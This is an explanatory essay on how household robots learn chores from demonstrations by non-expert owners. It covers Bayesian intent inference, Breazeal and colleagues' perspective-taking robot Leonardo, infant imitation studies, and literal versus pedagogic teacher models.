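# Can ordinary people teach robots? "Learn what I mean to teach" and how far it can be relied on

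## Teaching a robot without knowing how it learns

Learning from demonstration is a way to teach a robot a new task by example instead of by programming. A person does the task, or guides the robot through it, and a learning program turns the recording into something the robot can do by itself. Suppose the owner of a household robot wants it to clear the table after dinner. The table holds two dirty plates, a glass with some water left in it and a vase of flowers. The owner carries the plates and then the glass to the counter by the sink, leaves the vase, and tells the robot that this is how to clear the table.

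Another person would need no more than that. The recording, however, fits many different tasks:

- carry these two plates and this glass to the counter
- carry all tableware to the counter, clean or dirty
- carry only the dirty tableware
- carry away everything except flowers
- carry away whatever people have finished using
- carry plates first and glasses afterwards, whatever else is there
- put things on that exact patch of counter, even if something already stands there

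Each task that fits what the robot has seen is a hypothesis. For that one dinner, all the hypotheses call for the same actions. The next morning, the table holds a clean bowl, a newspaper and a cup of coffee that somebody is still drinking, and the hypotheses call for different things to be done with the coffee. Generalisation means doing a taught task correctly when the objects, the places or the exact request have changed, and a robot cannot do that without somehow settling on one hypothesis.

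### Ways of giving a demonstration

*Recent Advances in Robot Learning from Demonstration* (Ravichandar, Polydoros and colleagues, 2020) sorts demonstrations by what the person physically does. In kinesthetic teaching, the person moves the robot's arm through the task by hand while sensors in the joints record the motion. In teleoperation, the person controls the robot from a distance, for example with a joystick or a virtual-reality headset. In passive observation, the person does the task with their own body while the robot watches.

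Kinesthetic teaching records the motion in the robot's own joints, so nobody has to translate a human movement into a robot one. Roboticists call that translation the correspondence problem, and it arises because grippers and cameras work differently from hands and eyes. But a kinesthetic recording is only as smooth as the person's handling, and the method suits arms much better than legs or many-jointed robotic hands. Teleoperation works for those, and the teacher can be in another building, but it needs extra equipment and sometimes a good deal of practice. Learning by watching takes almost no effort from the teacher but is the hardest method for the learning program, which has to solve the correspondence problem and deal with fast movements and objects that drop out of sight.

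Speech usually supplements one of these methods. In *Robot Learning from Human Teachers*, Chernova and Thomaz (2014) describe a robot that follows its teacher through a task while the teacher says "take" or "drop" to mark the steps. The teacher can also tell the robot which of the things it senses are relevant. They also describe teaching by critique, in which the robot tries the task and the person scores the attempt, sometimes with a hand-held remote.

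How much the teaching method matters depends on the task. In *How Should We Teach Robots?*, Vanc, Behrens and colleagues (2026) had eight people teach a robot arm three small jobs by physically moving it, by joystick, and by hand gestures that the arm followed. All the participants found moving the arm easiest. Winding a cable around a fixture took them an average of 24 seconds that way, and over a minute with either of the other methods. The robot then wound the cable properly in 58 percent of replays, against 53 percent for the joystick and 49 percent for gestures. The joystick did better for picking up a peg, with 99 percent success against 88 percent for moving the arm. With only eight participants, the narrow gaps mean little.

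These figures also cover only replay. The robot repeated each recorded motion in the same arrangement as in the recording, and it failed mostly because of slipping grips, poor alignment and missing last steps. Misunderstanding the goal was rarely the cause, as one would expect, since a robot can replay a motion without representing what the motion is for.

### Choosing among hypotheses

Objects in a home don't stay where they were when a demonstration was recorded. Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling (2025), in *Rational Inverse Reasoning*, point out that the same actions can serve many tasks, and that the same task calls for different actions when the objects have moved. In one of their examples, a person puts a spatula and then a brush into a pot, intending that utensils go in upright and in order of size. The robot gets three demonstrations and no verbal description. It has to work out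 that size and uprightness matter, although the order could as easily be explained by which utensil was nearer. Intent inference means working out which task the teacher had in mind, beyond what the demonstration strictly shows.

Robots can now learn to copy a task from far fewer demonstrations. The usual methods need hundreds or thousands per task, and Zandonati and colleagues report that these methods can still fail when the layout changes. But according to Fox News' *Robots learn 1,000 tasks in one day from a single demo*, researchers publishing in *Science Robotics* taught a robot arm 1,000 everyday tasks with one demonstration each, in under 24 hours of demonstration time, and the arm coped with objects it had not handled before. If anything, this makes the choice among hypotheses more pressing, because one dinner rules out very few of the wrong ideas about clearing a table, while a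 hundred varied dinners would rule out most of them.

Bayes' rule is the standard way to make that choice with numbers. For a hypothesis h and a demonstration D,

P(h | D) = P(D | h) × P(h) / P(D).

P(h) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before the demonstration. P(D | h) is the likelihood, the probability that the teacher would give this demonstration if h were the task they had in mind. Multiplying the two and dividing by P(D), which makes the results for all hypotheses add up to 1, gives the posterior P(h | D), the probability of the hypothesis after the robot has seen the demonstration.

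Two of the hypotheses about the table are "all tableware", which we can suppose starts at a probability of 0.7, and "only dirty tableware", which starts at 0.3. At the first dinner, everything on the table except the vase is dirty. A teacher would do the same thing with either task in mind, so the likelihoods are equal and the probabilities don't change. At the second dinner there is also a clean bowl, and the owner leaves it on the table. Someone who wanted all the tableware cleared would do that perhaps one time in ten, out of forgetfulness, while someone who wanted only the dirty things cleared would do it nine times in ten.

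| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood of leaving the bowl | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tableware | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.07 / 0.34 ≈ 0.21 |
| Only dirty tableware | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.27 / 0.34 ≈ 0.79 |

Suppose that the bowl stood behind the vase, where the robot could see it and the owner could not. An owner who wanted everything cleared would then have left it too, so the likelihood in the upper row rises to about 0.9 and the posterior goes back to 0.7 and 0.3. The owner's movements are the same in both cases, but the robot's model of its teacher has changed, and the likelihood in the calculation depends on that model. Someone has to choose the one-in-ten figure by guessing how careful people are.

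Researchers have defined the likelihood and the prior in different ways. *Using perspective taking to learn from ambiguous demonstrations* (Breazeal, Berlin and colleagues, MIT Media Lab, 2006) defines the likelihood as the share of examples so far that fit the hypothesis, and gives more specific hypotheses a higher prior. After one example, every surviving hypothesis fits equally well, so the robot would start with the narrowest reading (these plates, this glass) and widen it as corrections came in. Zandonati and colleagues instead score how reasonable the person's actions would have been if the hypothesis were true. A detour counts as evidence that the person meant to stop somewhere along the way, but only if a more direct route was open. Their candidate hypotheses come from a vision-language model, an AI system trained on images and text, which supplies a rough sense of what people tend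 to want.

### Who the teachers are

An engineer who knew the robot's learning method would put a clean bowl on the table on purpose, so these problems mainly affect naive users, people who teach a robot without knowing how it learns. "Naive" here implies nothing about intelligence. In *Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment*, Moorman, Schalkwyk and colleagues (2026) plan to recruit people who look after older adults, including doctors, nurses, relatives and neighbours. The participants will teach a pair of robot arms over several visits to a realistic home, without live advice from a robotics expert.

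Researchers differ slightly on who counts as a non-expert. Breazeal and colleagues mean people without expertise in the particular learning algorithms the robot uses, which would include most professional programmers. Moorman and colleagues include only people with no experience of robotics or computer science. Sena and Howard (2019), in *Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration*, mean people with no relevant technical background. Breazeal and colleagues' 2006 definition is the one that matters for teaching, because teachers go wrong by not knowing how the particular robot will interpret an example.

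Consumer robots raise the problem because no maker can program them for every home in advance. A robot vacuum cleaner needs only a flat floor and a single button, as Chernova and Thomaz put it, but a robot that tidies a kitchen has to know where the family keeps its things and details only the family knows, such as that the knife with the red handle will rust in the dishwasher. Makers could gather far more data from real homes, but Moorman and colleagues want owners to do some of the teaching because gathering that data is slow and expensive and can expose private information.

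In 2014 Chernova and Thomaz did not foresee a time when people could buy a robot from a store to clean the house, cook breakfast and do the laundry. Companies now take orders for robots advertised for some of these chores, and some leave the teaching to the buyer. Flourish 1 costs $3,555, and its owner demonstrates chores with a phone app. The company promises that the robot can learn a chore in 30 minutes, with first deliveries due in December 2026. Digital Trends' *Flourish 1 promises to learn household chores in 30 minutes* reports that the announcement omits how many demonstrations this takes and how the robot copes with later changes. It suggests testing the robot with shoes left in a different spot the next morning. The Nori A3, at $1,688, has two arms on a wheeled base and comes with software that lets the owner prepare and adjust its movements. Ámbito's *El nuevo robot que te va a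 ayudar en tus tareas domésticas* attributes part of the low price to the time buyers must spend teaching it.

### Sensible demonstrations that mislead

Breazeal and colleagues point out that naive teachers may give demonstrations that make sense to a person but are "insufficient, incomplete, ambiguous, or otherwise 'flawed'" as a training set, the collection of examples that a learning algorithm needs in order to generalise. The problem is that the examples don't suit the learner. The first dinner was a good demonstration of table-clearing, but it was insufficient for learning whether to clear everything or only what was dirty.

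They do not define the three words separately, and the words overlap. In their example, a person shows a robot how to assemble a structure and says it is finished, unaware that one part, hidden from the person's view, is still loose. The robot can see the loose part and may conclude that fastening it is not part of the task. The demonstration is incomplete because a step is missing, and ambiguous because the robot cannot tell whether the teacher left the step out on purpose or did not know about it.

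Sena and Howard give more precise definitions. Let B be all the ways the robot ought to be able to do the task, b the demonstrations it has received, and R everything it can do after learning from them. A demonstration is incorrect if it is in b but not in B, for example if the owner drops the plate or forgets halfway through which object to clear. There are undemonstrated states if some part of B is in neither b nor R, for example if nobody has shown the robot how to clear a frying pan and it cannot work out how. A demonstration is ambiguous if it is so similar to earlier ones that the robot learns little or nothing from it.

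Sena and Howard use "ambiguous" more narrowly than usual. In the 2006 paper, an ambiguous demonstration leaves the robot with conflicting hypotheses. For Sena and Howard, it repeats information the robot already has. A repeat is often ambiguous in both senses, because a second dinner just like the first rules out no hypotheses, but a repeat can also come after the task is already clear. Sena and Howard attribute gaps to teachers who overestimate what the robot has learned and stop too early, and repeats to teachers who underestimate it and keep showing the same thing.

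Inattention causes a different problem. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) is based on the observation that people do not, or cannot, attend to everything that matters while they demonstrate. If a teacher handles something inconsistently, most learning methods treat it as something the teacher does not care about. So if the owner carries a dripping glass over a laptop one evening and around it the next, distracted both times, the robot may learn that keeping the laptop dry doesn't matter.

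### "Learn what I mean to teach"

In 2006, Breazeal and colleagues proposed a robot that could infer what a teacher intended even from an imperfect demonstration, and ask for clarification where it had to. They described the goal as "Learn what I mean to teach", a play on "Do as I say, not as I do". The robot was meant for "the average consumer", but the paper reports only one worked scenario, with the humanoid robot Leonardo and four coloured buttons, and no trial with naive teachers. It leaves open whether ordinary people, who do not know what the robot is missing, show enough for anyone to work out what they meant.

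There are four approaches to this problem. Breazeal and colleagues would have the robot work out what its teacher means. Other researchers would have it take the teacher literally, as someone who is doing the task well and not trying to communicate. Sena and Howard would help the person teach better by showing them what the robot has learned so far. Companies such as 1X (2026), which makes the humanoid home robot NEO, would do most of the teaching before the owner starts, using a model pretrained on a large body of general data such as internet video.

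## The view that the robot must work out what its teacher means

People often learn from flawed teaching. A father showing his daughter how to lay the table may take a phone call halfway through, put a fork on the wrong side and forget the glasses, but she will understand that the phone call was not part of the task. Breazeal and colleagues want robots to have the same ability. They expect naive users to teach a robot much as they would teach a person, so they think the robot should learn as a person would, treating each demonstration as evidence of what the teacher was trying to do. The idea draws on research with infants, a theory of how people understand one another, and a view of teaching as an exchange in which the learner takes part.

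### What infants copy

In *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, Meltzoff (1995) tested 40 children aged 18 months with five objects built in the laboratory, so that no child could have played with them before. One was a dumbbell made of two wooden cubes with a tight-fitting tube between them. An adult tried three times to pull the cubes apart, but each time a hand slipped off the end. In other tasks the adult tried to lower a string of beads into a cup or press a button with a stick, and missed. Ten children watched these failures, ten watched the adult succeed, ten saw the adult handle the objects without trying to do anything in particular, and ten saw no demonstration. Each child then had 20 seconds with each object.

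| What the children saw | Times they did the intended act, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Failed attempts | 40 |
| Successful demonstrations | 38 |
| Aimless handling | 10 |
| No demonstration | 12 |

Children who had seen only failures did the intended act as often as children who had seen it done. They were also nearly as fast, taking about five seconds with the object compared with four. A learner that only copied movements would have let its hand slide off the dumbbell. The children could copy movements too, since nine of the ten who saw the aimless handling imitated some of it.

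Meltzoff then built a machine with two pincers that gripped the dumbbell, pulled, and slipped off as the hand had. Of the 30 children who watched a person fail, 18 pulled the dumbbell apart, compared with three of the 30 who watched the machine, although children in both groups hardly looked away. Meltzoff concluded that children of this age already understand people, but not objects, in terms of goals and intentions. For Breazeal and colleagues, the infant is a learner who gets the right lesson even though every demonstration was flawed.

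Huang, Heyes and Charman (2002), in *Infants' Behavioral Reenactment of "Failed Attempts"*, doubted that the children needed to think about intentions. They repeated the experiment in London with copies of Meltzoff's objects and added two conditions. In one, children saw each object before and after the act, but a screen hid the act itself. In the other, they saw the relevant parts of the objects placed close together, but no successful or failed attempt. Over the full 20 seconds, children in both new conditions did the intended act as often as those who had watched a failed attempt or a complete demonstration. The complete demonstration led to more intended acts only when the researchers counted just the first thing each child did.

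These two explanations would lead to different robots. In Bayesian terms, Meltzoff's children use the likelihood, because they know how people behave when they are trying to pull something apart. The children in London may have relied on the prior, since a string of beads next to an open cup suggests putting the beads in the cup, whoever is holding them. If so, a robot needs to know a great deal about beads and cups and rather little about teachers. The result with the pincers is hard to reconcile with this explanation, because they slipped off the dumbbell just as the hand did, yet few children went on to pull it apart. Children may well use both kinds of knowledge.

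Evidence that infants reason about why a teacher chose a particular action is weaker. In an earlier experiment, infants were more likely to copy an adult who lit a lamp with the forehead if the adult's hands were visible, as if they thought the adult had chosen the odd method deliberately. Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues (2017), in *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act*, tested this with 63 children. Between 42 and 50 percent of them copied the forehead action from memory, compared with 5 percent of children who had not seen it, but the researchers found no sign that the children reasoned about why the adult had used the forehead.

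Adults clearly work out what other people mean, so these disputes don't undermine the goal of building a robot that can do the same. But they make the infant studies a poor guide to how to build it.

### Borrowing the robot's own machinery

Breazeal and colleagues based their design on simulation theory, which holds that certain parts of the brain both produce a person's own behaviour and work out what other people are thinking. For example, someone who sees a neighbour patting his pockets at the front door imagines being in his position and guesses that he is looking for his keys, without needing a general theory of how people behave.

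The theory suggests that engineers can reuse the software a robot already has for recognising objects, remembering them and learning tasks. Breazeal and colleagues run this software a second time on what the teacher has seen, to estimate what the teacher believes and is trying to do. The estimate has the same format as the robot's own results, so the robot can compare the two directly.

Berlin (2008), in *Understanding the Embodied Teacher*, a doctoral thesis from the same group, describes the design as assuming that the teacher has a body and mind "like mine". The simulated teacher therefore sorts the world into the robot's categories, reasons as the robot does, and differs from it only in what it has seen. Breazeal and colleagues imagine a robot that could tell that its teacher had mistaken a push control for a twist control, but the robot they built could not do that. It also could not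 represent a teacher who was tired or in a hurry.

Their view of teaching as an exchange partly makes up for this. In their account of human tutoring, the teacher shows a skill, the learner tries it, and the teacher adjusts the next demonstration after watching the attempt. The learner's face and gestures help by showing whether they have understood anything. Naive teachers stand to gain most from this.

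Leonardo has 65 degrees of freedom, or separate ways in which its parts can move, many of them used for expression. It looks at whatever the teacher points to and nods when the teacher announces the start or end of a task. If it can't make out a sentence, it leans forward and puts a hand to its ear. While it performs a newly learned task, it keeps glancing between the teacher and the object if its confidence in its best hypothesis is below 0.5. When it finishes, it leans forward with its ears pricked until the teacher says "Good!" or "Not quite".

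### Two sets of beliefs

Leonardo uses cameras to observe the people in front of it and the objects on the table. Each observation goes through a set of small classifiers for properties such as colour, shape, position and whether a light is on. A classifier returns a match score and a confidence, both between 0 and 1, and the robot keeps the result only if their product exceeds a threshold, usually 0.5. A match of 0.9 with a confidence of 0.5 gives 0.45, so the robot discards the result.

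The software then groups observations that seem to belong to the same object. If one camera detects a red button and another detects a light in the same place, the robot makes a single record, "red button, on". Breazeal and colleagues call these records beliefs. Each one includes a history, so the robot keeps its record of an object when something moves in front of it.

To model the teacher, the robot builds a second set of beliefs from a reduced set of observations. If O is everything its sensors report, the teacher's share is

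O′ = {P(o) | o ∈ O, V(o) = 1}.

V(o) is 1 if the person can see the thing observed and 0 otherwise. The robot projects a cone from the person's position in the direction they are facing, and treats anything outside the cone or behind a known barrier as invisible. P converts the positions of the visible things to the person's point of view.

Suppose the teacher sees a lit button, then somebody moves it behind a barrier and it goes out. Leonardo changes its own record to "off" but keeps "on" in its record for the teacher, who would still think the button is lit. Tagging each object only as visible or not would have been easier, but it would not have captured what the teacher remembers.

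When the robot starts learning a task, it takes a snapshot of both sets of beliefs. When the teacher says that the task is done, the robot takes another snapshot of each and compares before with after. This gives it two descriptions of the same demonstration, one based on the teacher's beliefs and one based on its own. The actions are the same in both, but the goals may differ. A goal consists of the features that identify an object, such as being a green button, and the change that the object should undergo, such as going from off to on.

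If the goals differ, the robot takes the teacher's version and searches its own beliefs for objects that fit the description but have not undergone the change. For example, the vase hides the clean bowl from the owner. The owner has carried away all the tableware in sight, so the goal on the owner's side can be "all tableware goes to the counter". The bowl is tableware and is still on the table, so the robot adds it to the list of conflicts.

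Leonardo then points at the first object on the list and looks at the teacher to ask whether that object needs doing too. It repeats the gesture every 45 seconds until it hears "yes" or "no". After a yes, it adopts the teacher's version and deals with the remaining objects itself. After a no, it keeps its own version, in which leaving the object alone was part of the task.

The robot then makes a Bayesian choice among all the goals that fit the chosen version. These range from goals about this one object to goals about every object of that kind. The robot weighs each goal by the share of examples it fits and by how specific it is, which depends on how many features it mentions.

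### Turning on all the buttons

In the example, a woman teaches the robot Leonardo to "turn all the buttons on". They face each other across a table with four buttons, one red, one green and two blue. Barriers hide both blue buttons from her but not from Leonardo.

In the first trial, she presses the green button and says that the task is done. As far as she could see, one press was enough, which implies that the red button was already lit. The most specific hypothesis for both her and Leonardo is "turn this green button on". "Turn every button on" also fits what she sees, because every button she can see is now lit. It does not fit what Leonardo sees, because two blue buttons are still dark, but "turn on every button that we can both see" does.

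In the second trial, she asks Leonardo to do the task. It presses the green button, nods, and looks at her with its ears pricked. "Not quite," she says, and shows it what is missing, which by elimination must be the red button. There are now two examples. Breazeal and colleagues do not print the share of examples that each hypothesis fits, but the shares follow from their definition:

| Hypothesis | Teacher's side | Leonardo's side |
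|---|---|---|
| Turn the green button on | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Turn every button on | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Turn on every button that both can see | same as the row above, since she sees no others | 2 of 2 |

The best hypothesis on the teacher's side is now "every button", and on Leonardo's side it is "every button that both can see". When Leonardo applies the teacher's hypothesis to its own beliefs, two blue buttons remain undone. It points at one and looks at her questioningly. She takes down the barrier and confirms that the blue buttons count, and Leonardo presses the one that is still off.

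So the robot learned the right task from two examples and one question, although no demonstration had included a blue button. Taking the teacher's perspective led it to ask the question, which the teacher answered. From its own view alone, the robot would have had good evidence that the blue buttons were exceptions. Breazeal and colleagues concede that the scenario has few features and needs little data, but argue that it still shows the advantage of taking turns with a teacher.

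However, the robot asks only when its beliefs differ from the teacher's. At the first dinner, the owner and the robot both see everything on the table, so the list of conflicts is empty and the robot does not ask whether clean dishes should go too. It follows its narrowest interpretation and waits for the owner to say "Not quite". This mistake is cautious, because the robot will leave a half-finished cup of coffee where it is, but correcting the mistake depends on the owner staying to watch. Later researchers have worked on robots that ask about a wider range of doubts.

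A person may also fail to notice something they can see. If the clean bowl is in full view but the owner forgets it while talking to a guest, V is still 1. The robot then records the owner as knowing about the bowl, so the omission looks deliberate.

### People and a robot on the same tasks

Leonardo's button lesson is one staged run, so it cannot show how often the method works or whether people learn this way. *Perspective Taking* (Berlin, Gray and colleagues, 2006), a companion study by the same group, compared the robot with people. In it, 41 people received four ambiguous lessons with foam blocks. Twenty sat opposite a teacher who demonstrated, and 21 saw still images of the same demonstrations with nobody in them.

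In the first task, the teacher put pegs into the holes of all the square blocks except a blue one, which a barrier hid from the teacher but not from the learner. A learner who considered what the teacher could see would conclude "fill all the holes", while a learner who didn't might conclude "fill all but the blue one".

In the second task, the researchers arranged the blocks so that some seemed to belong to the teacher and others to the learner. The teacher marked only the red and green blocks on the teacher's side. These were also all the triangles, bridges and long thin blocks on the table, so "mark the red and green ones" and "mark these shapes" both fit. The choice between these rules depended on whether the learner counted blocks that were not the teacher's.

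In the other two tasks, the teacher built something from blocks and asked for "the same thing". In one task it was a row of building-like shapes, and in the other it was the word "LiT", which read correctly from the teacher's side. Learners could turn the arrangement round so that it looked to them as it had looked to the teacher, or they could copy exactly what they saw, which made the word come out backwards.

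| Task | Group | Rule that takes the teacher's view | Rule that ignores it | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fill the holes | Facing the teacher | 6 | 1 | 13 |
| | Shown images | 1 | 12 | 8 |
| Mark the blocks | Facing the teacher | 16 | 0 | 4 |
| | Shown images | 7 | 12 | 2 |
| Copy the buildings | Facing the teacher | 12 | 8 | – |
| | Shown images | 0 | 21 | – |
| Copy the word | Facing the teacher | 14 | 6 | – |
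| | Shown images | 0 | 21 | – |

The groups differed greatly in every task, but not all of the difference comes from perspective taking. People facing the teacher saw the blocks move and then did the task themselves with new blocks, while the others saw only the results and answered by picking an image from a set. Someone choosing the picture that best matches another has good reason to choose the one that looks the same, which may be why all 21 people in the second group did so in both copying tasks.

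The researchers then gave a simulated Leonardo the same lessons. A person moved virtual blocks with a mouse, following the script from the human study. With perspective taking switched on, the robot learned "fill all the holes" and "mark the red and green blocks", and it turned the constructions round. With it switched off, the robot learned "all but blue" and the rule about shapes, and it copied the constructions as they looked. In every case, the robot learned the rule that was most popular among people in the matching group.

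Although the robot's rule was the most popular, many people did not choose it. In the hole-filling task, the one closest to the button scenario, only 6 of the 20 people facing the teacher chose the robot's rule. Thirteen chose other rules, based for example on how many holes the teacher had filled or where the blocks lay, and they hardly agreed among themselves. Over the four tasks, the robot's rule matched 48 of the 80 choices made by people facing the teacher, or 60 percent.

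The hole-filling result also suggests that seeing the teacher helped people avoid a wrong idea more than it helped them find the right one. Of the 20 people who saw the teacher, one learned "all but blue" or a similar exception, compared with 12 of the 21 who saw images. But most of the other 19 missed the teacher's rule, so even people cannot always work out what a teacher means from two demonstrations.

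The robot could not have made the human learners' mistakes because, as Berlin and colleagues point out, it could not represent number or spatial arrangement. The rules that divided the human learners were therefore not among its hypotheses. Berlin and colleagues reply that the robot considered fewer relationships between the blocks than people did, but attended to the right blocks. That is a fair defence of perspective taking as a way of directing attention. For a robot in a kitchen, though, most of the difficulty is the number of possible relationships, since a person clearing a table may care who used a cup or whether it belongs to a set.

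Two more choices made the match easier. When the two versions of a task disagreed, Leonardo asked in the button scenario, but in the companion study it assumed that the teacher's version was right. The researchers designed the companion study's tasks so that this assumption would favour one answer. They also changed the prior so that the robot preferred goals covering the broadest class of objects, described as specifically as possible, rather than the most specific goal. In the hole-filling task, a rule that lists the colours of the visible blocks fits just as well on the teacher's side as "fill all the holes", and the preference for breadth helps the robot choose "all".

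The researchers also gave the robot the teacher's viewpoint, which they treated as the same as that of the virtual camera that drew the scene. A home robot would have to work out the viewpoint from the position of the teacher's moving head, in a room full of things that block the view.

### Snacks in locked boxes

Three years later, Breazeal, Gray and Berlin (2009) reported the same 41 people and the same robot results in *An Embodied Cognition Approach to Mindreading Skills for Socially Intelligent Robots*, with more detail on who took part. The learners were MIT students and staff aged 18 to 40, and the teacher was a confederate, someone working for the experimenters. The study therefore tested whether naive people learn from a scripted teacher as the robot does, not whether they could teach the robot.

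The researchers say they developed the architecture and the learning system before running the human study and were pleasantly surprised by the match. This answers the suspicion that they fitted the robot to the results. However, they did extend the robot's hypotheses for these tasks by adding goals that cover one class of objects or another. Without such goals, the robot presumably could not have learned "red or green". They also say that their interest is in perspective taking and that any number of learning methods could be used with it. How well it would work with a method that considered thousands of hypotheses remains an open question.

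The 2009 paper adds an experiment with the physical robot, about helping, not teaching. Twenty people, one at a time, sat opposite a confederate and watched an experimenter hide cookies in one box and chips in another. In the simplest false-belief task, the confederate then left the room and the experimenter swapped the snacks. The confederate came back and tried to open the box that used to hold the cookies. Each participant had a packet of cookies and a bag of chips within reach and could help without speaking. The helpful response was to hand over the cookies, even though that box now held chips.

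Leonardo solves this with the same two sets of beliefs. It recognises that the person is reaching for a lock, and follows the steps it knows from unlocking the box to opening it and taking what is inside. The beliefs it attributes to the person say that the box contains cookies, so it infers that the person wants cookies. It then uses its own beliefs to decide how to help. Its hands were not dexterous enough to pass a snack, so it had a control panel that opened a small box of cookies or of chips near the person.

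In each of the five situations tested, 13 to 16 of the 20 people handed over the right snack, and some of the others helped by pointing. In three situations, two to four people handed over the wrong one. Some said they had trouble remembering where everything was and who had seen what. Leonardo opened the right box every time.

This may be the best evidence for perspective taking in the group's work, because it shows that tracking what someone else has seen is partly a matter of keeping records, which a machine can do more reliably than people. But the conditions were favourable. Ten motion-capture cameras followed the hands, heads and objects to within millimetres, and the actors wore headbands and gloves with reflective markers. The robot already knew all the steps that lead to getting a snack. It also settled on a single goal for the person, and Breazeal and colleagues write that in more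 complex settings it will need to consider several hypotheses and give each a probability.

### Watching people teach

None of these experiments let teachers teach in their own way, but Berlin's thesis comes closer. He paired 72 people as teacher and learner, on opposite sides of a table with 24 foam blocks in four colours and six shapes. The learner had a picture of something to build, but only the teacher knew the rule about which blocks to use. A sailboat had to use only red and blue blocks, and a truck had to use all the triangles and none of the squares. Neither person was allowed to speak.

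The teachers had very different styles. One sorted nearly all the blocks before the learner started building, pushing the yellow and green ones aside. Another waited for mistakes, then replaced the wrong block with a correct one. Teachers also tapped blocks, shook their heads, covered blocks with their hands and occasionally slapped the learner's hand lightly.

Berlin found two signals that a robot could measure easily. When a teacher moved a block at least 20 centimetres closer to the learner, the rule called for that block in 83 percent of cases and forbade it in 5 percent. When a teacher moved a block within five seconds of the learner moving it, the block was forbidden in 68 percent of cases.

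He then gave Leonardo's software recordings of 30 sessions for each figure. The software used only the teachers' movements, so that it could not benefit from what the human learner had worked out. After each movement, it updated the odds that each colour and shape was allowed. At the end, it classified the rule as being about colour or shape and ranked the possibilities. The human learners wrote down their guesses.

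| Out of 30 sessions | Human learner | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Sailboat: both parts of the rule right | 26 | 21 |
| Sailboat: one part right | 27 | 22 |
| Truck: both parts right | 4 | 10 |
| Truck: one part right | 26 | 20 |

The robot's lead on the truck probably means little. Avoiding the squares meant filling the gaps with triangles, so learners could finish the truck knowing only half the rule, and many wrote down only half. The robot always ranked all six shapes, and Berlin counted both halves as right if triangles came first and squares last. The robot also had an easier problem, since it considered only rules about colour and rules about shape, never rules that combined the two. Berlin developed the method on six other sessions, but the odds it gave each signal seem to be the ones he reports for these 30, which would make the results look better than they should.

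Even so, 21 out of 30 is a respectable score for software that used only where and when teachers moved blocks. The teachers were naive in that they were not adapting to a learning algorithm, but they were adapting to a person whose hesitations and mistakes they could see. People might teach a robot differently, and the thesis has only one live example of a person teaching one. In it, a teacher guided Leonardo through the sailboat on a large horizontal screen by pulling away a green block and pushing a red and a blue one closer. Leonardo finished the boat correctly, then built a smiley face in red and blue without help. Berlin suggests adding nodding, pointing and gaze as signals next, and using a robot that can move around and pick things up.

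In four of the truck sessions, the teacher misread the instruction to forbid squares and taught that all rectangles were forbidden. The human learner and the robot both correctly worked out what the teacher meant, so they learned the wrong rule.

Berlin got his odds by counting what teachers did with one set of blocks in two games. To use the same method for clearing a table, researchers would have to record many people teaching that chore, and do the same for every other chore. A more general method would need a model of why a teacher chooses one demonstration over another, so that a robot could estimate the odds for chores nobody had recorded.

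## The mathematical case for treating a demonstration as a message

A model of how teachers choose demonstrations can start from their aims. A robot that assumes its teacher wants the table cleared can work out which movements a person with that aim would probably make, and it can work out more about those movements if it assumes the teacher also wants to be understood.

An owner who is only clearing the table leaves the clean bowl where it is, but one who is teaching a robot might pick it up, hold it out towards the robot, shake their head and put it back. These actions don't help clear the table, so a robot that interprets them as teaching can infer that the bowl's cleanliness matters.

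*Showing versus doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) gives a simpler example with numbers. The sets {2, 2, 2} and {2, 18, 202} both illustrate "even numbers", and someone picking even numbers at random from a fixed list would be equally likely to produce either. But a learner who saw the first set would probably think the rule was "the number 2", so a helpful teacher gives the second. A learner who expects the teacher to be helpful can also discount "numbers below 300", which fits the second set, because a helpful teacher with that rule in mind would have included an odd number.

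### Two teachers and two robots

In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) turn this idea into four definitions. The versions below add two settings, λ and α, from the model that Ho and colleagues use.

A literal teacher simply does the task well. If v(D, h) measures how well demonstration D accomplishes task h, the probability that a literal teacher gives D is

T₀(D | h) ∝ exp(v(D, h) / λ).

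The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Dividing the right-hand side for each demonstration by its total over all possible demonstrations makes the probabilities add up to 1. When λ is close to 0, the teacher almost always chooses the best way of doing the task, and when λ is large, the teacher acts almost at random.

A literal robot assumes a literal teacher and applies Bayes' rule, with P(h) as its prior:

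R₀(h | D) ∝ T₀(D | h) × P(h).

A pedagogic teacher favours demonstrations that would lead a literal robot to the right task:

T₁(D | h) ∝ R₀(h | D)^α.

With α = 1, the teacher is twice as likely to choose a demonstration that would make the robot twice as confident in the right task. As α grows, the teacher gets closer to always choosing the clearest demonstration.

A pedagogic robot, which some researchers call pragmatic, assumes a pedagogic teacher:

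R₁(h | D) ∝ T₁(D | h) × P(h).

The two robots use the same rule and the same prior and differ only in the likelihood. The reasoning could continue to further levels, with a teacher who plans for a pedagogic robot and a robot that expects such a teacher.

### Grass or pavement

Milli and Dragan illustrate the definitions with a robot that watches a person walk somewhere and has to work out whether walking on the grass is allowed. The pavement is always allowed. If the grass is allowed too, the two routes are equally good. The robot starts with a probability of 1/2 that the grass is allowed.

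Suppose that λ is close to 0, so the teacher makes no slips. If the grass is forbidden, a literal teacher always takes the pavement. If it is allowed, a literal teacher takes each route half the time. So when the literal robot sees the teacher take the pavement, it calculates

R₀(allowed | pavement) = (1/2 × 1/2) / (1/2 × 1/2 + 1 × 1/2) = 1/3.

If it had seen the teacher on the grass, it would have been certain that the grass was allowed. A pedagogic teacher who wants to convey that the grass is allowed can therefore leave the literal robot at 1 by taking the grass or at 1/3 by taking the pavement, and takes the grass. If the grass is forbidden, the teacher takes the pavement. The pedagogic robot knows this, so it calculates

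R₁(allowed | pavement) = (0 × 1/2) / (0 × 1/2 + 1 × 1/2) = 0.

It can seem rash to become certain after one walk along a pavement. Counting cases shows that each robot is right about its own kind of teacher. Take 200 gardens, with the grass allowed in 100 and forbidden in 100:

| Teacher | Pavement walks where grass is allowed | Pavement walks where grass is forbidden | Share of pavement walks where grass is allowed |
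|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | 50 | 100 | 1/3 |
| Pedagogic | 0 | 100 | 0 |

The pedagogic robot learns from what the teacher could have done but did not. A literal teacher would mislead it, which is the main reason some researchers prefer the literal robot.

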